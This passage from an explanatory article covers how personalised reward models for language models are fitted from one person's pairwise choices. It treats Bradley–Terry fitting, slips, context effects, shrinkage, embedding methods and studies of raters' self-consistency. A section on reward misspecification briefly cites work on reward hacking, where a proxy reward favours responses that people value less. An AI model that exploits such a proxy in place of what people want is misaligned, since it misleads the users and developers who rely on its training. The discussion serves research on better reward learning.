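# Learning a reward model from one person's choices: context effects, label noise and reward misspecification

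## How choices become a reward

A reward model is a program that scores an AI system's responses, and each score should predict how much people will prefer that response. Companies that build language models, the systems behind chatbots, train reward models on choices in which a person sees two responses to the same prompt and picks one. The reward model then provides the judgements for the rest of the language model's training, which needs far more of them than people could give by hand. Most reward models pool the choices of many people. A personalised reward model can score the same response differently for different users, and its evidence about each user is that user's own choices, sometimes only a handful.

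People do not always choose the same way twice. Whether a score fitted to a person's choices captures anything lasting about them depends largely on why their answers change, and the standard method gives little information about why.

### From preference pairs to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) took its modern form in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which trained simulated robots and game-playing programs on people's choices between pairs of video clips. The clips lasted one or two seconds, contractors typically took three to five seconds to compare a pair, and a task needed between half an hour and five hours of human time.

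For language models, the method in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) starts with a model that already follows instructions. Developers sample two responses to each prompt and ask a person which is better. Each answer yields a preference pair, which consists of the two responses and a label marking the chosen one.

Next the developers fit the reward model, which is usually a copy of the language model with one small layer on top. The layer turns the copy's internal state at the end of a response into a single number. Training adjusts the copy until chosen responses tend to get higher numbers than rejected ones.

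Finally they optimise the language model against those numbers. It writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the high-scoring kind more likely. A penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point, because the scores are reliable only for responses that resemble the ones people compared. If the optimisation runs all the way to its best solution, the new probability of a response is proportional to

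old probability × exp(reward / β)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. With β at 1, a response that scores one point above another gains on it by a factor of 2.7. With β at 0.25 the factor is about 55. An error in the difference between two scores therefore becomes an error in behaviour, and a weak penalty magnifies it.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. DPO rearranges that formula so that the reward of a response equals β times the logarithm of the ratio of its new probability to its old one, plus a term that is the same for every response to the prompt. Developers can then fit the language model directly to the preference pairs, and its probabilities imply the reward. DPO relies on the same assumption about human choice as ordinary RLHF, so what follows applies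 to both.

### The Bradley–Terry model

That assumption is usually the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It makes the probability of choosing A over B a logistic function of the difference between their rewards:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The difference r(A) − r(B) is the margin. Christiano and colleagues compare it to the gap between two chess players' Elo ratings, which gives the chance that one player beats the other.

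To fit the rewards, developers minimise a loss. For each pair the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice the person actually made:

loss = −log P(chosen over rejected)

The table shows how this works for a few margins in favour of A. The last column assumes that the person gives two independent answers.

| Margin | Predicted share choosing A | Loss if the person picks A | Loss if the person picks B | Chance of the same answer twice |
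|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 | 61% |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 | 79% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.01 | 5.01 | 98.7% |

Each label shifts the margin between A's reward and B's in favour of the chosen option, with a force equal to the probability the model gave the other option. At a margin of 2, the model gives A a probability of 0.88, so a label for B pushes the margin down with a force of 0.88 and a label for A pushes it up with a force of 0.12. These forces balance when 88% of the labels favour A. If someone picks A 73 times out of 100 and the model is free to fit that pair, the margin settles at about 1.

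Real datasets seldom repeat a pair 100 times, and most pairs have only one label. With one label, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows. The margin is limited by other pairs in which similar responses won or lost, and by any limits the developers place on training. The 73% is then a share of choices across pairs that the model treats as alike, which is less precise than a share of one person's answers to one question.

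The formula uses only differences in reward, so scores of 3 and 2 predict the same choices as scores of 103 and 102. *Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* (2026) shows that adding a constant to every score never changes the predicted choices. With language models, people compare responses to the same prompt, so Rafailov and colleagues point out that the constant can even differ from prompt to prompt. A choice between two poor answers can therefore produce the same margin as a choice between two excellent ones, and one can't tell from the labels alone whether the person liked either answer. Christiano and colleagues rescaled the rewards to an average of zero, but this is a convention that adds no information.

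The model already allows for some inconsistency. At a margin of 1, the formula gives only a 61% chance that a person offered the same choice twice will answer the same way, so a reversal is consistent with the formula. But the model covers only one kind of inconsistency, in which the rewards stay fixed, each answer is drawn independently, and reversals become rarer as the margin widens.

### Why someone picks A today and B tomorrow

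Suppose a user, Ana, compares the same two responses, A and B, 100 times. A is shown first in 50 of the comparisons, and she picks it 75 times in total. The fitted margin is 1.1. At least three quite different histories could produce this margin.

Ana may firmly prefer A but, out of boredom, click at random half the time. She may like A only a little better, and her judgement wavers. Or she may always choose A when it appears first and choose it half the time when it appears second.

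Random clicking is an extreme case of a slip, an answer that fails to express the person's preference. *Testing the Generalizability of the Priority Heuristic to Two-Stage Decision Making Tasks* lists ordinary examples: a lapse of attention, a misread description, the wrong button. Slips fit the Bradley–Terry model badly because they do not become rarer when the better option is obvious. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming a 10% chance that a rater answers at random. Half of the random answers are right by chance, so the adjusted model predicts that raters choose the better option at most 95% of the time, however large the margin. The adjustment also reduces the effect of a single wrong click. On a pair with a margin of 5, a label for the worse option adds 2.9 to the loss instead of 5.0. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a set of test tasks with simulated raters,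 has one setting for slips, a 10% chance of reversing the label, and another for how sharply a rater tells good from bad.

The formula was designed for weak preferences. Ana's estimates of the two responses fluctuate, and because they are close together, their order sometimes flips. *Noise in Cognition*, a review of variability in human judgement, distinguishes this noise from general lapses, since noise in the estimates makes answers more variable when the options are close. If Ana also reverses herself on pairs where one response is clearly worse, lapses are the more likely explanation. This rough check requires repeated questions and some independent way to tell which pairs have a clearly worse response.

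In the last history the cause is a changed context. A context effect is a change in choice caused by how, when or beside what the options are shown, with the options themselves unchanged. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, writes the log-odds of a choice (the quantity that Bradley–Terry equates with the margin) as

default term + attention × true difference

where the true difference is the one the person would see after weighing everything relevant. The default term collects the effects of order, format and whatever catches the eye. Attention matters too: a choice can be hard because the responses are close in value, or because the difference is large but difficult to notice. Both produce a split near 50–50, and a Bradley–Terry fit gives both a margin near zero. Xing proves that choices alone, without further assumptions or measurements, cannot separate the reward from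 the attention and the defaults. That holds with unlimited data.

Context can strongly affect choices because people often have no ready-made answer. A constructed preference is one that a person forms while answering, from whatever considerations are then salient. With a non-attitude, the person has no preference on the matter and answers because someone asked. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) accepts that a 75% choice rate can be a real, weak preference that is worth training on. It objects that the same model assigns rewards in the same way to non-attitudes and to answers that follow wording or presentation order. The paper also accepts that many comparisons involve a clear difference in quality, where stable preferences are likely. The doubt is greatest for unfamiliar or value-laden questions.

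### Reward misspecification

Reward misspecification is a mismatch between the reward a system is trained on and what the person values. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses a narrower definition, in which the learned reward, or proxy reward, is misspecified only if it ranks responses differently from the true objective. A model that ranks responses correctly but exaggerates every margin is not misspecified under this definition. The exaggeration still affects training, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β.

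*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates the failure with a simple model in which the proxy reward is a weighted sum of a true part and a spurious part. Suppose the weights are 0.7 and 0.3. Response A scores 0.6 on what Ana values and 0.2 on something irrelevant that swayed her choices, such as a confident tone. Response B scores 0.5 and 0.9 on the same measures. The totals are 0.48 for A and 0.62 for B, so the proxy reward is higher for the response that Ana values less.

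Slips, weak preferences and context effects need different treatment, and a fix for one can make another worse. A developer can handle slips by using a loss that tolerates a few wrong labels, or by asking again, since independent mistakes become easier to spot as answers accumulate. A weak preference needs no correction, and deleting Ana's 25 choices of B to "clean" the data would make her mild preference look absolute. With a context effect, collecting more labels under the same conditions only makes the model more confident in the wrong conclusion, so the developer has to vary the conditions or record them. Some of this variation is worth learning, as when a user wants short answers on a phone and long ones at a desk. A model without the setting as an input will average these into a preference the user doesn't have.

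*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong and Bhatia, 2022) shows that small biases in behaviour, missed by the model of human choice, can cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. It also identifies reasonable conditions under which the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the human model. The damaging biases were constructed adversarially, so they do not show what ordinary human bias does. In Xing's less contrived example, a person compares three items in pairs, with A the best and C the worst, and attends ten times as closely to B against C as to A against C. Most choices in each pairing favour the better item, yet the Bradley–Terry fit ranks B above A. Such uneven attention seems quite likely in practice, when some flaws are obvious and others take ten minutes to find.

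### One person instead of a crowd

All of this is harder with one person's data. In the simplest case, a single margin of 1 estimated from independent answers, 2,000 labels give an estimate accurate to within about 0.1 either way. With 20 labels, the range runs from roughly 0 (indifference) to 2 (a clear preference). Low attention widens the range further. Xing calculates that halving the attention behind each answer quadruples the number of labels needed to tell which option the person favours.

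Pooling labels from many people also cancels out many temporary influences, because people answer at different times and in different moods. A bias they share, such as a preference for whichever response comes first, remains unless the developers shuffle the order. One person's labels often come from a single sitting, in which case even the temporary influences don't cancel out. If Ana was tired and impatient that evening, her mood affected every label.

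A person's preferences can also change within a single sitting. *Value construction through sequential sampling explains serial dependencies in decision making* reports a snack-choice experiment in which some pairs appeared twice in a session. The more trials there were between the two appearances, the less likely people were to repeat their choice. Under Bradley–Terry with fixed rewards, the gap should make no difference. Lambert raises the same concern about labelling for RLHF, where preferences can shift over a long run of examples that the model treats as independent.

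Psychologists can separate error from real change in one person's preferences by repeating questions within a block. They assume that the true preference stays the same during the block and count disagreements between the answers as error. According to *individual true and error model getting the most out of limited data* (2020), such experiments often take several sessions of an hour or more each, which is a lot to ask of someone who wants help with a short task such as writing an email.

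There is still a strong case for personalising. In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) imagine a question on which 51% of users prefer one response and 49% the other. Standard RLHF in effect models a single average user, so giving everyone the majority's choice leaves 49% unhappy. If each user has a firm view, a model personalised to each of them can satisfy everyone. But the same split would appear if every user were almost indifferent and picked the first response 51% of the time. Personalising would then gain nothing, and a model fitted to one answer from each user would treat chance differences in their answers as firm differences in preference.

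## Fitting a reward model to one person

Training a separate reward model for every user would take far more choices than most users make. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) say that a reward model usually needs thousands of labels, while a willing user might supply ten or twenty. Practical methods therefore learn most of the model from other people's choices and fit only a small part to the individual, though which part varies by method.

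| Method | Shared by all users | Personal to one user | What happens when a new user arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted features | The features | One weight per feature | A small regression fits the weights |
| User embedding | An encoder and a reward network | A short list of numbers describing the user | The encoder computes the list from the user's choices |
| Choices in the prompt | The whole language model | The text of past choices | The choices become part of the input |
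| Meta-learned start | The features and a starting set of weights | The adjusted weights | One or a few training steps adjust the weights |

Other systems adjust the language model itself, using personalised versions of DPO or test-time training (a short round of training on the user's examples at the moment of use). They face the same shortage of labels.

### Shared features, personal weights

The method that is easiest to inspect writes the reward of response y to prompt x, for user u, as

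r_u(x, y) = w_u · φ(x, y) = w_u1 φ_1(x, y) + … + w_ud φ_d(x, y)

A neural network computes φ, a list of d features that is the same for all users, and w_u contains user u's d weights on those features. If one feature tracks formality, a positive weight on it means the user prefers formal responses, and a negative weight means the user prefers informal ones. The margin between two responses is the weighted sum of their differences on each feature, and the Bradley–Terry model converts that margin into the probability that the user chooses one response over the other.

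Barreto and colleagues call this a reward-feature model. They take Gemma 1.1 2B, a small Google language model with about two billion parameters, and replace its final layer with d outputs. In many of their experiments d is 32, so the personal part of the model is 32 numbers. During training, the developers fit the features and the raters' weights together, using only ordinary preference pairs and an anonymous code for each rater. When a new user arrives, they freeze the features and fit only that user's weights. Each preference pair is now 32 feature differences and a label, so fitting the weights is logistic regression, a standard calculation in which any local optimum is also the global one.

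Barreto and colleagues found that the rater codes matter. When they fitted personal weights to the features of an ordinary reward model, trained without the codes, it did no better than the same model without personal weights. Training on pooled labels does little to make a model keep a feature that half the raters like and half dislike.

No one has to tell the system which features to look for, but the features it finds may not match any trait people have a name for. Shenfeld and colleagues point out that the split between features and weights is not unique. Doubling every feature and halving every weight leaves all the rewards unchanged, and so does mixing the features together and adjusting the weights to match. A weight of 1.4 on the third feature therefore means nothing on its own. When they asked GPT-4 to name the main directions afterwards, it gave labels such as "Informal vs. Formal",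 but the data came from simulated users they had built to differ in such traits.

Two other groups proposed the same formula at about the same time, but with differences that affect what a personal weight can express. In *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), short for low-rank reward modelling, the weights cannot be negative and must add up to one, so each user is a blend of a few shared reward functions. Representing someone who dislikes jargon requires a shared function that penalises jargon, because a function that rewards it cannot have a negative weight. A user who answers almost at random is also awkward to represent, because the weights cannot all be close to zero and the fit has to find a blend of functions that cancel out.

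Shenfeld and colleagues' version, PReF, allows weights of either sign and any size, so near-random answers produce small weights. It begins with a table of choices, one row per user and one column per preference pair, and uses singular value decomposition to find the few patterns that best reproduce the table. It then fits the choices in the ordinary way, starting from those patterns. The procedure needs many people to judge the same pairs, which seldom happens in real datasets. The design of PRISM, a collection of choices by about 1,500 people from 75 countries, prevents such overlap. Shenfeld and colleagues used language models playing the part of users to supply the missing judgements, so the features partly reflect how language models simulate differences between people.

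### Eight choices out of ten

A single feature is enough to show how sensitive personal weights are. Let φ be 1 for a concise response and 0 for a long one. Ana compares ten pairs, each with one concise and one long response of otherwise equal quality, and picks the concise one eight times. The margin in every pair is w, so the best fit makes the predicted share equal to the observed share:

1 / (1 + exp(−w)) = 0.8, which gives w = ln(8/2) = ln 4 = 1.39

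If Ana answers again and two of her eight concise choices switch to the long response, the weight falls by about 70%, to ln(6/4) = 0.41. If her two long choices switch to concise instead, she picks the concise response every time. The loss then keeps falling as w grows, so no finite weight minimizes it.

This can happen even if Ana hasn't changed. If her chance of picking the concise response stays at 80% on every pair, she will pick it six times or fewer in about 12% of such sets of ten, and all ten times in about 11%. The standard error of the weight at eight out of ten is 1/√(10 × 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.79, so a fitted weight of 1.39 is still just about compatible with indifference.

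Optimisation then magnifies the difference. With β at 0.25, a weight of 1.39 multiplies the odds of a concise response over a long one by 256, while a weight of 0.41 multiplies them by 5.

### Shrinkage towards the shared model

The standard way to limit such swings is shrinkage, which pulls a person's weight towards a value that suits users in general. The developers choose the w that maximises

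log-likelihood of the person's choices − (λ/2)(w − w₀)²

where w₀ is the shared weight and λ sets the strength of the pull. For someone who picks the concise response k times out of n, the best w satisfies

k − n / (1 + exp(−w)) = λ(w − w₀)

The left side is the number of concise choices beyond what the model predicts. The further w is from the shared weight, the larger this surplus must be. The table uses a λ of 2 and a shared weight of 1, at which a typical user picks the concise response 73% of the time.

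| Concise choices out of 10 | Weight fitted alone | Weight with shrinkage | Predicted share of concise choices with shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | No finite weight | 1.74 | 85% |
| 8 | 1.39 | 1.18 | 76% |
| 6 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 66% |
| 2 | −1.39 | −0.22 | 44% |

Ana's two changed answers now move her weight by 0.50 instead of 0.98, and choosing the same way all ten times no longer breaks the fit. The drawback appears in the last row. Ben picks long responses eight times in ten, so he is exactly as consistent as Ana, yet the model predicts that he is close to indifferent. With 100 labels in the same proportion, his weight would reach −1.14 and the prediction would be 24%, near his actual 20%. Someone with unusual tastes has to give many more labels than a typical user to get an equally good model.

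The penalty is equivalent to assuming that people's weights are spread around w₀ in a bell curve with variance 1/λ. If that is roughly true, shrinkage improves estimates on average but makes them worse for people far from w₀. Shrinkage is designed to handle chance variation. A typical user would produce Ben's ten choices by chance less than once in a thousand sets, but might easily produce them if something about the setting favoured long responses that day. Shrinkage pulls Ben's weight back by the same amount whether his tastes or his circumstances were unusual.

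Methods also differ in where they pull a new user's estimate. PReF penalises the size of the weights, so it shrinks them towards zero, which describes a user who is indifferent to everything the features measure. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas, 2026) starts each new user from a mixture of several typical profiles, learned from earlier users' sessions. In principle this suits Ben better, provided that the earlier users included enough people like him. The paper's main test is a tutoring benchmark in which language models play students who choose between answers in six teaching styles. The method assumes that each student's preferences stay fixed throughout the session.

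Meta reward modelling uses meta-learning, which means training a system to adapt well from little data. Here, training looks for starting weights that adapt well to a new user. *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) splits each training user's choices into a small set for adapting and a larger set for checking. The method takes one training step from the shared starting weights on the first set and measures the loss on the second. It then adjusts both the shared weights and the features to reduce the loss after such a step. To fit a new user, it starts from the shared weights and takes one or a few steps.

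Stopping after so few steps is a form of shrinkage. One step of size 0.1 on Ben's ten choices changes his weight by 0.1 × (2 − 7.3), from its starting value of 1 to 0.47, so the model would still predict that he prefers concise responses.

Cai and colleagues try to protect people like Ben by giving extra weight in training to users whose choices the model still predicts badly after adapting. They describe these users as having "unique or inconsistent feedback". Users with unique tastes deserve the extra weight, but inconsistent users may have no stable preferences to fit, and a high loss could come from either. On PRISM, accuracy for the worst-served tenth of new users was 37.9% with the extra weighting and 37.2% without it, a difference within the variation between runs. Both figures are below chance partly because each person has few test choices, so some users land in the bottom tenth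 through bad luck.

### Embeddings and prompts

Variational preference learning (VPL) replaces the regression with a network that computes a description of the user. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, first use a language model to turn each response a user has compared, together with its prompt, into a list of numbers. An encoder combines these lists and the labels into a user embedding, z. More precisely, it outputs a mean and a variance for each number in z. A second network takes a sample of z and a new response and returns a reward, r(x, y, z). Training maximises

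log-probability of the user's choices given z − γ × KL(distribution of z, standard bell curve)

KL measures how far apart two distributions are, and γ sets the weight on that distance. The second term is another form of shrinkage, since it pulls every user's description towards a common default.

All users share the encoder and the reward network, and only z is specific to each user. The encoder computes a new user's z in a single pass, from as few as two to eight answers in the language experiments. The reward can also depend on z in more complicated ways than a weighted sum. However, there is no longer a simple equation for how far two changed answers will move the reward, because that depends on what the encoder learned from other people. In tests by Bose and colleagues, the embeddings barely changed as users supplied more examples.

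Poddar and colleagues say they set out to model disagreement between people, each of whom may be perfectly rational, more than inconsistency within one person. A key assumption of their method is that the answers given to the encoder represent the user without noise.

The embedding can also stop carrying any information about the user. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, demonstrated this by creating an opposite for each user, with every choice reversed. A working encoder flips the sign of the mean of z for the opposite user and keeps the variance the same, while a failed one gives both users the same z. On a simple dataset of preferences about pets, the encoder worked with a language model of three billion parameters and failed with one of eight billion. On more varied prompts, where simulated users cared about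 qualities such as honesty or helpfulness, the embeddings of different kinds of user merged into one cluster. Kim and Kim suggest that the encoder fails because noisy feedback makes z unreliable and because the reward network can predict many choices from the responses alone. The system is then in effect one reward model shared by all users. Their remedy includes a training penalty that pushes opposite users towards opposite embeddings, which keeps the encoder from ignoring a user's labels, including any that are wrong.

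Putting a person's past choices in the prompt requires no personal parameters. One template in *EpiPersona* (2026) lists earlier conversations, the two responses the user saw in each and the one they picked, then asks which of two new responses the user would prefer. A template in *P-GenRM* (2026) includes the user's description of themselves and responses they preferred before. A person can read and correct this record, and a self-description can supply reasons that the choices leave out. But the developer has no λ to set, so how much two contrary answers count depends on the language model and the wording of the prompt.

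*EpiPersona* also prompts the language model to separate stable preferences, such as values and personality, from dynamic ones, such as the style or purpose of the moment. This distinction is useful when a person's choices vary with the setting. But a short history of choices may fit several such divisions equally well, and the prompt adds no evidence for choosing between them.

### Uncertainty about a person's weights

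A weight of 1.39 produces the same predictions whether it is estimated from ten labels or a thousand, although the estimate from ten is far less certain. PReF calculates this uncertainty but uses it to choose the next question for the user. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) introduces variational reward factorisation, which builds the uncertainty into the reward.

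An encoder first turns each of the user's preference pairs into a bell curve, with a mean μᵢ for what the choice suggests about the user and a variance σᵢ² for how unclear the suggestion is. The method then combines the curves, giving clearer ones more weight:

1/σ_u² = Σ 1/σᵢ²  and  μ_u = σ_u² × Σ μᵢ/σᵢ²

If one pair gives an estimate of +1 with a variance of 1 and another gives −1 with a variance of 4, the combined estimate has a mean of 0.6 and a variance of 0.8.

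Each shared reward function has its own bell curve in the same space. The method measures the squared Wasserstein distance from the user's curve to each of these, which reflects differences in both centre and width, and gives the nearest functions the largest weights. The weights sum to one, as in LoRe.

The last step reduces the margin when the shared functions disagree about a pair. If μ is the weighted average of their margins and s² the weighted variance, the probability of a choice uses

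μ / √(1 + πs²/8)

in place of μ. Suppose two functions carry equal weight and give margins of 3 and −1. The average is 1, which would ordinarily mean a 73% chance of choosing the first response. The variance is 4, so the adjusted margin is 0.62 and the chance 65%. Training on such pairs also has less effect on the model.

Lee and colleagues illustrate the result with four PRISM users. One with three consistent choices had an uncertainty of 0.75. Another with ten choices spread over five styles had 0.56, which was higher than for a user with ten choices concentrated on two. A weakness of the combination formula is that every added pair lowers σ_u, even if it contradicts the others. Two equally clear pairs that suggest +1 and −1 give a mean of 0 and half the variance of either, as if the user were known to be neutral. The contradiction can still reduce margins later if it leaves the weights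 spread over several functions, but σ_u doesn't reflect it. A high σ_u also doesn't show whether the user answered carelessly or wants different styles for different questions. Lee and colleagues leave adapting to context and to changes over time for future work.

On PRISM, the adjusted probabilities differed from actual choice rates by an average of 2.7 percentage points, compared with 8.4 for an ordinary shared model. On choices between summaries of Reddit posts, with 150 training labels per user, the average gap was 12.2 points, slightly worse than the shared model's 11.6.

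### More people or more labels from each

All these methods depend on the shared part, and developers have to decide how to spend a limited number of labels on it. Barreto and colleagues prove a bound that helps. Suppose m raters give n labels each, and the loss is scaled to lie between 0 and 1. For any given model, with probability at least 1 − δ, the difference between its loss on those labels and its average loss over the whole population of users is at most

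(1/3m) × [g + √(g² + 18gm(W/n + B))], where g = ln(2/δ)

The within-person term W measures how much the loss varies across one person's choices, averaged over people. The between-person term B measures how much people's average losses differ. When m is large, the bound is close to √(2g(W/n + B)/m).

Only W is divided by n, so extra labels from the same raters average out the variation within each person but can't show what people outside the group are like. Extra raters reduce both terms. For illustration, if W is 0.04, B is 0.01 and δ is 0.05, the bound with 100 raters is 0.074 with one label each, 0.047 with ten, and 0.042 with unlimited labels. If the developers instead collect 1,000 labels from 1,000 raters, one from each, the bound drops to 0.020.

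Taken literally, the bound favours collecting one label per rater. This suits estimating a model's average loss, but not learning features, because a single label from each person can't show patterns the features have to capture, such as whether people who like concise answers also like informal ones. Barreto and colleagues present the result as a guide to the trade-off and acknowledge that recruiting so many raters may not be feasible. A second version of the bound covers choosing the best model from a large set, and it grows only slowly with the size of the set.

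Besides inconsistency, W includes differences in difficulty between prompts, so it would be above zero even for someone who always gave the same answer to the same question.

When the model is adapted to Ana alone, she is the whole population, so B disappears and more labels from her bring the estimate closer to the truth. But the proof assumes that her labels are independent draws from the prompts and choices the model will have to predict, and labels she gives in a single evening when she is tired don't meet that assumption.

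## How consistent people are with their own earlier judgements

How much to shrink a person's estimated weights, and how uncertain to be about them, depends on how reliable a single label is. The simplest way to measure this is to ask the same person the same question again. Developers rarely do this, because repeating a question takes as much effort as asking a new one. The evidence therefore comes from a few studies, some of them very small and some on related tasks, such as rating how harmful a request is or choosing which patient should get a kidney.

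### Four kinds of answer

Ghafouri and colleagues classify answers by what produces them. They call a stable preference "genuine" and allow that it may vary slightly if the person hasn't fully settled on a view.

| Kind of answer | What lies behind it | What happens when the person answers again |
|---|---|---|
| Stable preference | A view the person already held | The answer stays much the same across days, wordings and orders |
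| Constructed preference | A judgement formed on the spot from whatever is salient | The answer changes when something else becomes salient |
| Non-attitude | No view on the matter | The answer changes although nothing in the content could justify it |
| Measurement artefact | A failure of the question or the rating process, such as a misread response | At least one answer makes no sense as a judgement of the response |

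PRISM, in which people scored chatbot responses on a scale up to 100, contains a clear example of a non-attitude. On three occasions, one person wrote "Hello" and received the same reply, "Hi there! How can I help you today?", which they scored 10, 50 and 100. It is hard to think of a view about greetings that would produce all three scores.

Ghafouri and colleagues illustrate constructed preferences with *PluriHarms* (2026), a benchmark in which US-based annotators rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. One prompt asked for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms. Another asked for a plan to raise the reactor's power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing the automatic shutdown. They consider these the same request, yet one annotator rated the first 100 and the second 0.

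Neither example is conclusive. The person who scored the greeting may have moved the slider carelessly. The annotator saw each reactor prompt only once, so a slip cannot be distinguished from a reaction to the wording. To attribute the difference to wording, we would need the same person to rate each version at least twice, and their ratings to differ more between versions than between repeats of the same version.

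Asking people the same question twice can expose some measurement artefacts. In one PRISM conversation the model repeated the user's question back, and the same person scored this response 47 on one occasion and 1 on another. They probably hadn't read the response when they gave it 47. Other measurement problems don't show up when questions are repeated. If Ana takes "helpful" to mean informative and Ben takes it to mean emotionally supportive, both can answer with perfect consistency while judging different things.

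### Conflicting scores in two datasets

To estimate how common inconsistency is, Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM for pairs of near-identical prompts from the same person and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by 15 points or more. Of 683 pairs, 136 (19.9%) met this criterion. This estimate is shaky because only 65 of the 136 had the same prompt and the same response. In nearly all the others, the person had given different scores to different responses to one prompt, as raters are supposed to do.

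The paper also reports that the median annotator gave conflicting scores on 56.4% of their own similar pairs. In an appendix, the same two thresholds classify 54.9% of a much larger pool of 43,933 pairs as inconsistent. PRISM showed people several models' responses to their opening prompts, so ordinary preferences between responses may account for much of this figure too.

The researchers looked more closely at the 44 inconsistent pairs in which the prompt, response and model were identical. The average gap in these pairs was 35 points. They classified 25 as non-attitudes (57%), 14 as constructed preferences (32%), four as measurement artefacts and one as a genuine preference that hadn't settled.

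The researchers classified each exchange by their own reading of it, and one of their criteria was whether anyone could plausibly hold a preference about the content. Unsurprisingly, they classified all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar pleasantries as non-attitudes, and none of the 18 involving opinions, values or creative and practical tasks. The 57% therefore largely reflects how many of the cases were pleasantries. The sample contains only people who contradicted themselves, so it can't show how common non-attitudes are among answers in general.

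No one rated an identical prompt twice in *PluriHarms*, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared ratings of seven pairs of similar prompts. The ratings differed by at least 15 points in 35.7% of 673 comparisons. In four of the pairs, one prompt was arguably worse than the other, for example by asking for more graphic animal abuse, so the figure again includes differences that a careful annotator might well make. The three pairs that the researchers judged equivalent are more informative about consistency.

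| What both prompts asked about | Average rating, first wording | Average rating, second wording | People whose ratings differed by more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding reactor safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

The reactor wording moved the average by 15 points, so many people shared some of its effect. With the app, more than a fifth of people changed their rating by over 30 points, but the increases and decreases cancelled out and the average hardly moved. The app wording would therefore barely affect a model trained on everyone's ratings, but a model fitted to one of those people would depend on which wording that person saw.

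People can judge text more consistently than this. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) asked annotators how similar two responses were, then showed them the same pair in reverse order after a long delay, and found high consistency. Similarity may be easier to judge than harm, because judging harm means deciding what counts as harm as well as how much of it there is.

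### Filtering out inconsistent annotators

The most striking result in Ghafouri and colleagues concerns what happens when developers keep only the consistent annotators. The researchers grouped the harm prompts into themes such as privacy and self-harm. For each annotator and theme they calculated

inconsistency ratio = variance of the ratings within the theme / expected variance in random sets of that annotator's ratings

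A ratio near 1 means that an annotator's ratings vary as much across prompts on the same theme as across prompts picked at random. Annotators with below-median ratios, the more consistent half, rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the rest did. Ghafouri and colleagues also drew five annotators at a time and took a majority vote on whether each prompt was harmful, using a rating of 50 as the cut-off. They report that filtering out the inconsistent annotators changes the majority label for 18.6% of prompts.

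In the appendix, 17 labels flipped relative to a vote of all annotators when only consistent annotators voted, and 11 flipped when only inconsistent ones did. *PluriHarms* has 150 prompts, so the 17 flips are about 11%. The headline figure seems to add the two counts, since 28 out of 150 is just under 19%.

Another problem is that the ratio may select strict annotators as much as consistent ones. Someone who rates a harmless question about privacy 5 and a request for help with stalking 95 will have a high variance within the theme because they distinguish sharply between the two, while someone who rates anything to do with privacy near 90 will have a low variance. Selecting strict annotators would raise the average rating and flip borderline prompts even if nobody had contradicted themselves. Ghafouri and colleagues instead interpret the result as evidence that inconsistent answers lean towards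 permissiveness. They leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

In their analysis, inconsistency ratios varied more between themes than between annotators (variances of 0.036 and 0.008), and demographic, political and psychological traits predicted almost none of the variation. This is a reason to be wary of sorting people into good and bad annotators. The same person may have settled views on some topics and improvise on others.

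### Wavering as a weak preference

An economist might argue that the usual model, Bradley–Terry, already allows for people contradicting their earlier choices. It is a random-utility model, which gives each option a fixed value plus a random part that is redrawn for each choice. If someone picks one option over another 75% of the time, the model treats this as a real but weak preference.

Ghafouri and colleagues agree in cases where the person weighs legitimate considerations differently on different occasions, but they object to treating non-attitudes and reactions to wording or order the same way.

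A random-utility model handles non-attitudes better than it handles wording effects. If Ana has no preference and chooses at random, her fitted margin correctly approaches zero as labels accumulate. But she may give only ten labels. Random choices split 8–2 or more unevenly in 11% of such sets, and the model would then treat her as having a clear preference. More labels fix this problem, but they don't remove the effect of wording.

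A defender could add parameters for each annotator and each item to capture these patterns too. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that different kinds of answer need different treatment, since a developer should drop a non-attitude but ask a better question when someone has reacted to the wording. A richer model might help tell these answers apart if the dataset included repeated questions and recorded their wording and order, but few preference datasets do.

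### The same comparison three days later

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (October 2026) comes closer to the task that personalised reward models face. It collected judgements from 87 people on pairs of responses to their own past ChatGPT queries. One response in each pair drew on the person's stored memories and the other did not. Participants could call either response "much better" or "slightly better", or say that the two were about the same.

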